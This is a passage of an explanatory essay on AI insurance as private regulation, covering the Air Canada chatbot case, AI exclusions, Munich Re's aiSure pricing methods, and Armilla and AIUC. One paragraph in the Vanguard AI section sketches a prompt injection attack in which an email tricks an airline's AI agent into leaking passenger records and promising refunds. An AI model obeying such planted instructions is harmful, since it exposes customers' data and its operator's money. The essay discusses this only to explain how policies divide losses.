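# AI insurance as private governance: Munich Re's aiSure and later products

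## Insurance as private regulation, and what ordinary policies cover

AI insurance covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause to the companies that run them or to other people. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold it since 2018. Its product line, now called aiSure, pays when a model performs worse than promised. Armilla, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and others have followed with liability cover for AI errors and for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. These insurers examine a system before they cover it, and they can refuse cover, charge more or demand changes. Regulators have some of the same powers, and legal scholars have argued for years over whether insurers who hold them reduce harm.

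Most companies that use AI have no such policy. They have ordinary business insurance, which insurers wrote without AI in mind. Many insurers have now obtained permission to exclude AI from that coverage.

### A refund that did not exist

Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that passengers could claim the cheaper bereavement fare retroactively, but staff later told Moffatt that this was not allowed. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, Law360 reported, but the tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News'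 *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812, according to Fox Business' *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info*.

The case has become the insurance trade's standard example of an AI "hallucination", a confident falsehood from a language model. The example is slightly shaky because, as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out, the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

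The airline paid, and it hardly needed an insurer for a loss of C$812. If the chatbot had told 10,000 passengers the same thing and each had won the same sum, the bill would have been C$8.12 million. An airline could insure against such claims by paying a yearly price, the premium. If its policy had a deductible of C$250,000 (the part of a loss that the airline keeps) and a limit of C$5 million (the most that the insurer will pay), the insurer would pay C$5 million and the airline would pay the other C$3.12 million. The insurer may also have bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and could then recover part of its payment.

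The policy also weakens the airline's incentive to take care, because much of the money that better testing saves in refunds goes to the insurer instead of the airline. This effect is called moral hazard, and it increases with the policy's limit.

### What an insurer can do about it

An insurer that wants to pay fewer claims has to counter moral hazard, and its methods look much like regulation. Cristian Trout, a researcher at AIUC, lists most of these methods in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

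An insurer's bluntest tool is to refuse cover. Refusal has force where customers cannot go without insurance. Mortgage lenders require homeowners' insurance, for example, so home insurers help decide which houses people can buy. An airline can run a chatbot uninsured, so refusal alone might change nothing. A gentler tool is to base premiums on risk. If an airline whose chatbot misquotes one fare in a thousand pays a lower premium than an airline whose chatbot misquotes one in fifty, fixing the chatbot saves money every year, whether or not anyone sues. But the insurer must be able to measure the difference in error rates, or the discount is a guess. A deductible makes the airline pay for small errors, which gives it a reason to prevent them. It gives the airline much less incentive to prevent an error that costs many times the deductible.

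An insurer can also write safeguards into the contract. It might require the chatbot to answer fare questions only from the published tariff and pass everything else to staff. The airline complies because it would otherwise lose its cover. Monitoring lets the insurer detect later changes, such as when an airline passes a test in January and switches to a cheaper model in March. Both the safeguards and the monitoring depend on the insurer's power to investigate a claim and refuse to pay if the policyholder has broken the terms.

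Safety research is different because it gives everyone more precautions to choose from. US car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have shaped vehicle design for decades. This example comes from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study of the AI market by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

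### Do insurers reduce harm, or only repair their own damage?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers could regulate some fields better than the state. Any regulator has to set standards, decide who may act, check what happened and determine the remedy, and each step requires information that is costly to gather. Insurers gather much of it anyway to price risks and settle claims. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, the two write that government regulators have no such advantage on average and are not paid by results. Where insurers do regulate better, the law would need only a simple rule, such as absolute liability or no liability, and insurers would handle the detailed regulation.

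Ben-Shahar and Logue give housing as an example. They observe that most buyers cannot tell how a house will stand up to high wind, fire or an earthquake, and that the US federal government does little to regulate this. State and local governments typically adopt model building codes. Insurers influence this system through both the codes and their enforcement. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, a principal author of US fire codes, in 1896, and according to CSIS, insurers still grade communities on enforcement and price accordingly.

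Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that when insurers address moral hazard, they are mostly trying to restore some of the incentive to be careful that insurance itself removes. Reducing risk below the level that would exist without insurance is much harder, and they doubt that insurers often manage it. Skeptics can also cite Trout's examples of insurers that underpriced risk to win market share, failed to coordinate with each other, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

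The dispute depends on what insurance is compared with. Having no insurance is the same as having an unlimited deductible, so no deductible can make a rational, solvent company more careful than it would be uninsured. Any improvement on that level of care has to come from another feature of insurance.

Trout identifies where insurance has a net regulatory effect, which he defines as the reduction in harm that remains when insurers' loss prevention more than makes up for the moral hazard their cover creates. In an invented example, an uninsured company would cause $1 million of harm a year. Insurance makes it less careful, which adds $200,000, but the insurer's tests and conditions remove $300,000, so the net regulatory effect is $100,000 of harm avoided. If they removed only $50,000, harm would be $150,000 higher than without insurance. This measure leaves out the separate benefits of spreading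 risk and buying specialist help.

Insurance can improve on how an uninsured company would behave only if that company would take too little care. Trout lists reasons it might. A company may own too little to pay for all the harm it could do, so it ignores any harm beyond what it could pay for; lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It may also be racing a competitor or expecting a government bailout, or its managers may be too optimistic. These distortions determine how large a net regulatory effect insurance could have. How much of that effect insurers achieve depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

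Trout finds much less potential for insurance to act as private regulation when risks are small or accidents hurt a company's own customers, because customers as well as courts punish bad products. Air Canada's chatbot looks like such a case, since the airline could easily pay and the error made news. Trout's work calls for careful reading because his employer sells AI insurance, although he states that it did not fund the research, and his model allows for insurance making matters worse.

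### Silent AI

These tools work only if the insurer asks about the AI, and until recently insurers usually didn't. The term for this is "silent AI", meaning risk that a policy may cover because its wording neither includes nor excludes AI. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) examines the main US policy types one by one, and the example of the 10,000 misinformed passengers can be tested against each type in the same way.

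Commercial general liability insurance is the standard policy for harm to people outside the business. It pays when the policyholder is legally liable for injuring them or damaging their property. It often excludes purely financial losses such as an overpaid fare, so the airline would probably get nothing.

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, is a closer fit, because it covers mistakes in a company's services that cost other people money. The dispute would be over whether answering fare questions is one of the insured services. According to Munich Re, versions written for technology companies also require the "failure of a technology product or service". A single wrong answer about refund rules, of the kind language models occasionally give, may not count as a failure, though months of wrong answers might well.

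Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems, and Air Canada was not attacked. Some cyber policies would also cover a technology failure, but Munich Re doubts that a one-off hallucination would qualify as one.

Coverage depends on the type of harm. If a hardware shop's chatbot recommends mixing two cleaning products and a customer ends up in hospital, the shop's general liability policy very likely covers the claim. Such policies cover whatever they do not exclude, and in 2024 they did not exclude AI. Munich Re counted bodily injury and physical damage among the AI losses that existing insurance already covered. It also warned that policy wordings differ and that published analyses had reached contradictory conclusions.

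A customer may discover after a loss that it has no cover, and an insurer may owe claims it never charged for, sometimes under several policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the vast majority of AI agent risk in this silent category. It cites one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results is suggestive at best. Stronger evidence comes from the Lloyd's Market Association, which found in 2025, according to CSIS, that insurers collected little data on AI use when underwriting (deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions). In Trout's terms,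 silent AI can bring moral hazard, to the extent that companies assume they have cover, with almost no regulatory effect to offset it.

### The exclusions of 2026

Where policies don't mention AI, insurers could either name it and price the risk, which is called affirmative cover, or add an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from coverage. For standard policies, they have mostly prepared to add exclusions.

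The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most US general liability insurers build their policies. In January 2026 it made three optional generative AI exclusions available for them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description:

| ISO form | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
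|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from the policyholder's products or finished work |

The definition is wide. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that it includes any machine-based learning system or trained model that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. The exclusion can also apply when AI has only a slight connection to the loss. In an example from Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim on that job. These forms would not have affected Air Canada, because general liability insurance hardly covered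 its kind of loss anyway. They do remove cover for the hospital case, the AI loss for which ordinary cover was most secure.

Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were among the first to approach regulators, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might be enough to void the cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had also filed to use either the ISO forms or equivalents.

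State regulators approved more than 80 percent of such requests, according to the news outlet The Information, as cited by CSIS and PYMNTS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, later counted 4,078 filing records across 49 states and the District of Columbia up to July 31, of which 2,369 were in force.

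A filing allows an insurer to use a clause in one state, but does not show that the insurer has added it to any policy. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The claim that thousands of policies already contain exclusions may be true, but a count of filings cannot establish it.

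By the autumn, brokers, who arrange insurance for buyers, were objecting to broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that claims so far had been very limited. His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI is part of an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported both remarks. ISO had confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Affirmative cover was also growing, though from a small base. In June, the specialist insurer CFC wrote AI explicitly into seven product lines.

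Lam defends exclusions on the ground that without them underwriters might refuse to insure a client at all. That is a fair point about the insurer's position, but it doesn't help a client whose chatbot is excluded. A contractor who checks every AI estimate by hand loses the same cover as one who checks none. Neither learns from the exclusion what a safe system would look like, and neither can regain the cover by building one. In Trout's model, an exclusion restores the uninsured baseline, removing both the moral hazard and the insurer's loss prevention. The company bears its own losses again, so it may take more care, or it may just use less AI. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal", which seems accurate, but its suggestion that uninsurable activities are effectively prohibited goes too far for clauses that insurers may not yet be using.

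### Vendors' copyright promises

If a rights holder sues a business over an AI model's output, the company that made the model may cover the loss. In 2023, Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each announced copyright indemnities for business customers, promising to defend such cases and pay. Adobe's applied to certain images that enterprise clients made with Firefly, its image generator. OpenAI's applied to ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform, but not to the free chatbot. Microsoft required customers to keep its content filters and other guardrails on, and both Microsoft and Google excluded deliberate infringement.

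The vendor's promise resembles insurance because it covers an uncertain loss and sets conditions, including a required safeguard that an underwriter might also impose. But the customer pays no separate premium, and the vendor carries the risk on its own balance sheet, with no independent insurer to pool it with the unrelated risks of others. If one model reproduced the same protected work for thousands of customers, all the claims would fall on the company that built it. Unlike an outside insurer, however, that company can repair the model.

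AI vendors' indemnities cover only intellectual property claims. CSIS, which in 2026 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's Vertex AI platform as offering them, notes that they do not extend to bodily injury, defamation, employment discrimination or regulatory penalties. For those, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other vendors' terms are comparable. These contracts also typically give no warranty of performance. An airline whose bought-in chatbot misquoted a fare to 10,000 passengers could recover at most a year's fees from the vendor, and quite possibly nothing.

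## Munich Re's aiSure: how AI performance is tested, priced and insured

Munich Re's aiSure insures an AI vendor's promise to compensate customers if its model falls below a minimum accuracy. Without such a promise, a vendor can struggle to win over a cautious bank, but a start-up may not have the money to keep one. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* and *Insuring Generative AI*, the first policy, in 2018, covered an anti-fraud model, and the first for a large language model followed in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

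Banham reports in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (2022) that few customers bought the policy at first. Sales rose as more businesses came to depend on machine learning, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team.

In February 2026 Mosaic, a Bermuda-based specialist insurer, also began selling the cover, with limits of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic's cyber specialists underwrite and market the product, and Munich Re contributes analytics and its experience of AI risks, according to Mixides (2026) in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. The insurer iTOO has brought aiSure to South Africa. Moonstone's *When AI becomes the risk, who will insure it?* reports that more than 100 prospective clients had approached iTOO, though they may not all have bought a policy.

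### Three forms of cover

The original form of aiSure backs a vendor's guarantee. Barker, for instance, uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers pledge as collateral. According to Munich Re's *aiSure* product page, Barker guarantees its valuations to lenders and pays the difference if they are wrong, and Munich Re covers those payments.

Another form covers a company's own losses from a model it built or bought. Munich Re gives the example of a carmaker that relies on AI for its final quality check. In a second example, from Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the policy pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That standard is harder to apply than an error rate, because someone has to decide what a human valuer would have done.

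The liability form covers lawsuits, such as a claim that a university's admissions model discriminated against a protected group. A court decides whether anything went wrong. Michael Berger, then head of Munich Re's AI insurance team, said in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance* that his team translates discrimination into an error ratio, measured against a chosen fairness metric. The insurer can then price the risk. But some fairness metrics are mutually exclusive, and Munich Re concedes that the insured can lose in court even if its model does well on the agreed metric.

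### What sets off a payment

For the first two forms, the policy has a performance trigger, a measured threshold that must be breached before it pays. Berger described two versions in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024). The policy can pay for every error from the first one on, or only once the error rate crosses an agreed line. Both versions pay regardless of what caused the errors, and nobody has to prove negligence. This covers one-off errors that professional liability policies may not.

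Each policy has its own threshold. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*: a valuation within 10 percent of the final sale price, 95 percent of defects found, or 98 percent of frauds caught. To settle a claim, the parties compare the model's predictions with what happened.

A small change in the payout formula can triple the payout. Suppose a payment company faces 10,000 frauds of €200 each in a year, and its vendor has guaranteed that its model will catch 99 percent of them, allowing up to 100 misses. The model catches only 98.5 percent, so it misses 150. A policy that covers only the 50 misses above the threshold pays €10,000, while one that covers every miss once the threshold is exceeded pays €30,000.

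Munich Re's public descriptions are compatible with both. In its white paper on generative AI, a vendor guarantees to catch at least 99 percent of frauds and Munich Re pays "the losses incurred", which could mean either sum. In the example on its questions page, the vendor guarantees to catch every fraud, so every miss breaches the guarantee. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides for actuaries by Prosiegel, a Munich Re underwriter, describes the business as insuring "the risk of errors above expectation", which suggests the €10,000. Paying for every miss after a breach would also make the payout jump at the threshold. Munich Re would pay nothing for a year with 100 misses and €20,200 for a year with 101, so anyone who stood to collect would have good reason to look for one more.

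### How Munich Re examines a model

Munich Re starts with the process that produced the model. According to Prosiegel, the underwriters look at the business problem, how the data was prepared, how the model was trained, and how it will be monitored and updated. They are looking for ways the model could go wrong later. For example, its training data might not resemble the customers it will serve, or nobody might be responsible for noticing when its accuracy falls.

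Then they test the record by examining how performance varied over time and across subsets of the data, and how the model performs under stress. A high average can hide poor performance on some subsets. A fraud model that catches 99 percent of fraud overall might catch 99.9 percent of card fraud but only 90 percent of fraudulent bank transfers, and a customer that handles mostly transfers would soon make a claim.

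Underwriters can do this without understanding how the model works internally. Berger told Computer Weekly that the approach works for any "black box", as long as the customer is open with the insurer. The underwriters do need a record of the model's past predictions and the actual outcomes, which a new model may lack.

The underwriters use that history to estimate how likely the model is to underperform in future. Munich Re does not publish its pricing formula, but its researchers have published methods for making such estimates.

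### Estimating the failure rate

*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Oxford and Munich Re, adapts a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Ordinarily, a user chooses a confidence level, say 98 percent, and calculates a range around each prediction that will contain the true value at least that often. An insurer instead starts with a range fixed by the contract, such as €20,000 either side of a house's predicted sale price, and wants to know how often the true price will fall outside it.

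Singh and colleagues therefore reverse the procedure. They find the widest conformal range that fits inside the contract's range and use its failure rate as their estimate. The true price cannot fall outside the contract's range more often than it falls outside this narrower one, so the estimate is conservative.

In the simplest case, with a fixed tolerance and no change in the data, this comes down to counting. Suppose the insurer has 999 past sales that the model never saw in training. The model's error exceeded the tolerance in 19 of them. The estimated failure rate is

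(19 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 20 / 1,000 = 2 percent.

The extra one in the numerator treats the next, unseen sale as a failure, and it makes the estimate cautious. If the true failure rate is *p*, the insurer will find 999*p* failures on average, so the estimate will average (999*p* + 1) / 1,000, which is never less than *p*. Without the extra one it would average slightly less than *p*. (A simplified formula in the paper's appendix leaves it out and would give 1.9 percent, but the main definition gives 2.)

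The guarantee is that the true failure rate is no higher than the average estimate across all the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn. The estimate from any single set can still be too low. If the true failure rate were 2.5 percent, the insurer would have about a 13 percent chance of finding 19 or fewer failures in 999 sales, and would then set its price too low. The guarantee also averages over all kinds of house, so the failure rate for rural cottages could be much higher than the overall rate, which is one reason to test subsets separately.

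To check the method, Singh and colleagues simulated data for which they could determine the true failure rate. The outcome averaged about 85, and they counted any error above 10 as a failure. They tried four kinds of model, whose typical error ranged from 5.4 to 10.5, on datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases, and repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. The method's average estimate was never below the true failure rate. Estimates from the basic version, which sets aside part of the data for calibration, varied more than those from versions that reuse the training data. One of those versions, jackknife+, came closest to the true rate, but its guarantee is weaker. The failure rate is proven only to be at most double the estimate, so an estimate of 2 percent guarantees a rate of no more than 4 percent.

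The simple calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but in business they often don't. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. If rural houses made up 10 percent of past sales and will make up 30 percent of future ones, the insurer can count each rural error three times as heavily and each urban error a little less. In a further simulation, only the versions with such weights still gave cautious estimates as the shift grew, while the unweighted ones understated the risk. But Singh and colleagues gave the method the correct weights, which an insurer would have to estimate.

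Reweighting does not help with concept drift, which is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If house prices fall by a fifth, a house with the same features sells for less, and the 999 past sales are no longer a reliable guide to the model's errors. The guarantee no longer holds, and the true failure rate could be far above 2 percent. Singh and colleagues leave concept drift to future work and name finance as a field where such changes happen abruptly. Many of aiSure's customers are in finance.

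The 2023 proof applies to models that predict numbers, but fraud detection, aiSure's first use, relies on a model that sorts payments into categories. Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, adapted the method to categories and tested it on five image datasets. It remained cautious on all five, but they could not prove that it always would. On the datasets with the most categories, it could overstate the risk considerably, which would make cover too expensive. They also left drifting data for later work. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), which came mostly out of an internship at Munich Re, addresses a version of this problem for language models.

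It is unclear how far this work determines actual premiums. Michael von Gablenz, who now leads the AI insurance team, says in Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that the company uses its research to develop its pricing and underwriting. He does not say that it prices every policy by inverse conformal prediction, and it probably could not do so for bespoke policies.

### From a failure rate to a premium

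The premium depends on the gap between a model's true performance and what its vendor guarantees. In the earlier example of 10,000 frauds of €200 each, the vendor guarantees a 99 percent catch rate, and the policy pays only for misses beyond the 100 this allows. If the model's true catch rate is 99.2 percent and it catches or misses each fraud independently, it will miss 80 frauds in an average year and more than 100 in only about 1 percent of years. The insurer's expected payout from chance alone is then roughly €10 a year. If the true catch rate is exactly 99 percent, the model will breach the guarantee in nearly half of all years, and the expected payout rises to about €800, some 80 times as much.

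An insurer would charge far more than €10 for the first model, since it also has to cover its costs, its uncertainty about the true catch rate and, above all, drift. Still, the example shows why underwriters care so much about where the threshold lies. Munich Re also appears to charge by volume and set a separate limit for each guarantee, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is based on public materials that included no policy wordings.

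### What generative AI changes

Language models are harder to test than fraud models, which are either right or wrong about each payment. A language model can give many acceptable answers to the same question, and it may summarize contracts well but do arithmetic badly. In a white paper, Munich Re sets out what it would need before insuring a language model against hallucinations or harmful output.

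The vendor has to tie the cover to a single specified task and limit the topics and format of users' queries. Both sides have to agree on what counts as an error. The tests have to cover all permitted questions, or at least a representative sample. An airline chatbot that only answers questions about refunds could meet these conditions. An error would be any answer that contradicts the published fare rules, and the airline could check a sample of answers every week. The conditions would be much harder to meet for a general-purpose agent that books flights, writes code and answers email.

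Munich Re would accept continuous testing with human feedback where sensitive data make full testing impossible, as in medicine or law. It can also cover copyright and privacy claims in a similar way if the parties agree on a measure of similarity to protected works or on a set of simulated attacks, though courts are free to ignore those measures.

Most vendors build on a foundation model that another company maintains and can change without much notice. Munich Re therefore expects closer monitoring from them, and says it could pause the cover when it detects or expects a significant drop in the foundation model's performance, or adjust the guaranteed threshold or the fee. These measures also limit the insurer's exposure to losses that many customers share. Such losses are a real concern because *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, by Munich Re researchers Li, Sarna and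 Lin (2025), found substantial correlations between the errors of models with a common foundation.

The insurer's right to pause cover is a serious weakness for the customer. An airline buys the policy partly because an update might make its chatbot worse, and the insurer could withdraw cover at that moment. Lowering the threshold would also hurt the airline, which would keep paying for a weaker guarantee. The airline could protect itself by testing each new version before switching, where the supplier allows that, and encouraging such tests may be the clause's most useful effect.

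### Safer systems or better customers?

Munich Re's technical review partly serves to screen products. According to Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* page, it exists so that only reliable products obtain coverage. This keeps bad models out of the insurer's portfolio, but vendors can still sell them uninsured. A rejected vendor might fix its model and reapply, using the review of its data and monitoring to decide where to start. Testing a finished model's record, by contrast, mostly separates good risks from bad ones.

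Continuous monitoring is more promising. Berger described a claim in which the relation between a model's inputs and outputs had changed and the client's monitoring did not detect the change quickly enough. The client took a couple of months to restore the model's performance, during which its automated decisions were wrong unusually often. Better monitoring would have reduced the loss, whoever bore it, and would also have helped the people affected by the decisions.

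Under a policy that pays for errors above expectation, the premium mainly rewards predictability. This makes it a weaker tool for reducing errors than it looks, although von Gablenz has called it a "soft regulation" signal of a model's quality. A vendor that promises to catch 90 percent of frauds and reliably catches 91 could pay less than one that promises 99 and gets results that vary around that figure, although the first misses roughly nine times as many frauds. Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?* quotes von Gablenz telling the Financial Times that Munich Re was comfortable with error rates "from very low to high", which the premium would reflect. A customer who compares the two promises will prefer the second vendor, so the pressure to reduce errors comes from the customer, while the insurer makes the promise believable.

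Insurance may also make the customer less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Munich Re's questions page presents this as a selling point. It suggests that guarantees can replace the proof-of-concept trials (POCs) in which buyers test a product, and asks "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" An insurer that has examined the model thoroughly may judge it better than a small bank can, but the bank's trial would have used the bank's own data, where a mismatch with the training data would show up. And if a fraud model wrongly blocks honest customers, a guarantee about how much fraud the model catches pays those customers nothing.

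aiSure also does little to encourage human review as a safeguard. iTOO markets it for decisions that AI makes on its own. The company told IT-Online that if a lawyer checks a draft from an AI tool, the risk belongs under professional indemnity insurance instead.

### What outsiders can check

Munich Re names some of its customers, including the anti-fraud company FUGU, the security company Deep Instinct and SeismicAI, which sells earthquake warnings. The best-documented case is MKIII, a start-up with 11 employees whose software screens borrowers for US credit unions and community banks. Its cover pays if borrowers default more often than the model predicted and the cause is "excess errors" in the model. It excludes defaults that result from interest rates or a weak economy. After a recession, it could be difficult to separate losses due to model errors from those due to the economy.

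The only public hint about prices also comes from MKIII. Lucas reports that lenders on its platform together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. These figures are too imprecise to calculate a premium rate, and they include business from other insurers, such as Greenlight Re. MKIII's co-founder said the main benefit for lenders was that they could hold less capital against their loans.

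Little is public about claims beyond Berger's recollections. Besides the client with the slow monitoring, he described a fraud model that happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data had contained. Nobody had made a mistake and nothing systematic had changed, but performance fell and the policy paid out. He had not seen a loss caused by a data science team's error. Bertram also says, without giving numbers, that the product has claims experience.

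Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re does not publish loss data for aiSure. The public materials also don't show how many policies the company has sold, how many applicants it has turned away or how much it has paid out. Records of AI incidents can't replace this data. In a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026, Leung and colleagues found none that involved model drift, although seven insurance products appeared to cover it. Berger's client lost money to drift when its data changed, but the news rarely covers a fraud or credit model that slowly gets worse.

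## Armilla and AIUC: liability cover tied to technical testing

Munich Re tests AI models and pays the claims itself if they fail. Armilla and AIUC also test AI systems and design policies for them, but other insurers pay the claims.

### From model evaluation to Lloyd's

Armilla, founded in Canada in 2020, evaluates and audits AI models. In 2023 it joined the Lloyd's Lab, the London insurance market's accelerator for start-ups. According to Lloyd's in *Armilla AI*, the company designed a product warranty and a liability policy there and secured more capacity (the amount of risk insurers agree to carry) from Lloyd's syndicates.

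Armilla is a coverholder for syndicates, the insurers that trade in the Lloyd's market. The syndicates have authorized it to issue policies on their behalf, within terms agreed in advance, and they pay the claims, each for its own share. If one syndicate had taken 60 percent of a policy and another 40 percent, they would pay $3 million and $2 million of a $5 million claim. Armilla would pay nothing, but syndicates that lost money by relying on its judgment could withdraw its authority.

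Armilla's warranty, like aiSure, backs a vendor's promise about performance. In April 2025, Armilla also launched a liability policy with Chaucer and other Lloyd's underwriters. It pays legal costs and damages when someone sues a company over harm from an underperforming AI tool.

A mistake alone does not trigger the liability policy. In *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times report that Armilla republished, the company gives the example of a chatbot that answers correctly 95 percent of the time at first and later only 85 percent of the time. If its vendor had also given a warranty of 95 percent, the two products would respond roughly like this:

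| What happens | Warranty | Liability policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays at 95 percent and a customer sues over a wrong answer | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Accuracy falls to 85 percent and nobody sues | Pays the buyer | Pays nothing |
| Accuracy falls to 85 percent and a customer sues | Pays the buyer | Pays legal costs and damages |

A fall from 95 to 85 percent accuracy is easy to detect in a sample of 200 answers, because the insurer would expect about 30 errors instead of about 10. A fall to 94 percent would produce about 12 errors, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

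Connecting the fall in accuracy to a lawsuit is harder. If the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, it makes 5,000 errors at its original accuracy and 15,000 at the lower one. A customer who sues can prove that an answer was wrong, but there may be no way to tell whether it was one of the 10,000 extra errors. The policy has to specify whether it covers every claim once accuracy has fallen.

Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. Under that condition, a chatbot expected to answer 95 percent of questions correctly could meet the standard while always getting the bereavement rule wrong, and the airline could have misinformed 10,000 passengers without triggering the policy. Armilla's launch announcement (2025) describes a broader trigger, including "critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies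 leading to damages", so a buyer would need to check the policy's actual wording.

The narrower trigger limits moral hazard, because the company still pays for its chatbot's ordinary errors. But it also excludes many of the errors a customer might most want to insure.

Preet Gill of Lockton, a broker that sells Armilla's products, told the Financial Times that an ordinary technology policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities.

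### Dividing a loss between policies

In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla launched Vanguard AI, which combines Chaucer's cyber and technology insurance with Armilla's separate AI liability policy. According to the launch announcement (2026), the AI policy has an aggregate limit (the most it will pay for all claims in the policy period) of $25 million or more per organization. The cyber side has a limit of $10 million. Because the limits are separate, a large AI claim does not use up the cover for a data breach.

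Chaucer's policy is the first to cover ransomware, system outages and failures in technology services. Armilla's covers wrong outputs, underperforming models and the actions of AI agents where no cyber event has occurred. The two companies have agreed in advance to divide the claim by type of harm when an incident involves both kinds of risk.

The rules would matter most in a prompt injection attack, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. An attacker might, for example, use an email to trick an airline's AI agent into publishing passenger records and promising refunds to thousands of people. The attack looks like a cyber event, but it works by changing how the AI behaves. Dividing the loss by type of harm might assign the cost of the leaked records to the cyber policy and the refund claims to the AI policy. If the total loss were $20 million and the insurers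 treated it all as cyber, the airline would recover at most $10 million.

Piers Tuggey, Chaucer's head of cyber, said the concern was that AI "starts to distort coverage lines it was never priced for". Vanguard AI is one way to address silent AI, and it leaves the buyer with more cover than an exclusion would. It also gives the insurer a separate record of AI claims, which would help it price later policies.

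### AIUC's standard, audits and insurance

AIUC emerged from stealth in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed*, 2025). It has since raised $40 million, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026). According to Fortune (2025), AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, arranges audits against it, and offers liability insurance priced according to how safe the system is. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* gives a maximum of $50 million per policy and quotes AIUC as saying that "the world's most trusted insurers" back the cover, without naming them.

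AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The July 15, 2026 release contains 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 specific measures, called controls, that meet those requirements, and says half of the controls are mandatory.

Munich Re studies a model's past record, while AIUC's testers try to make an agent fail. An agent that fails on 1 percent of hostile prompts will not necessarily fail in 1 percent of ordinary conversations, because most customers are not attacking it. The tests can reveal a weakness, but an insurer still has to estimate how often anyone will exploit it and how much each failure will cost.

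### One requirement, from control to cover

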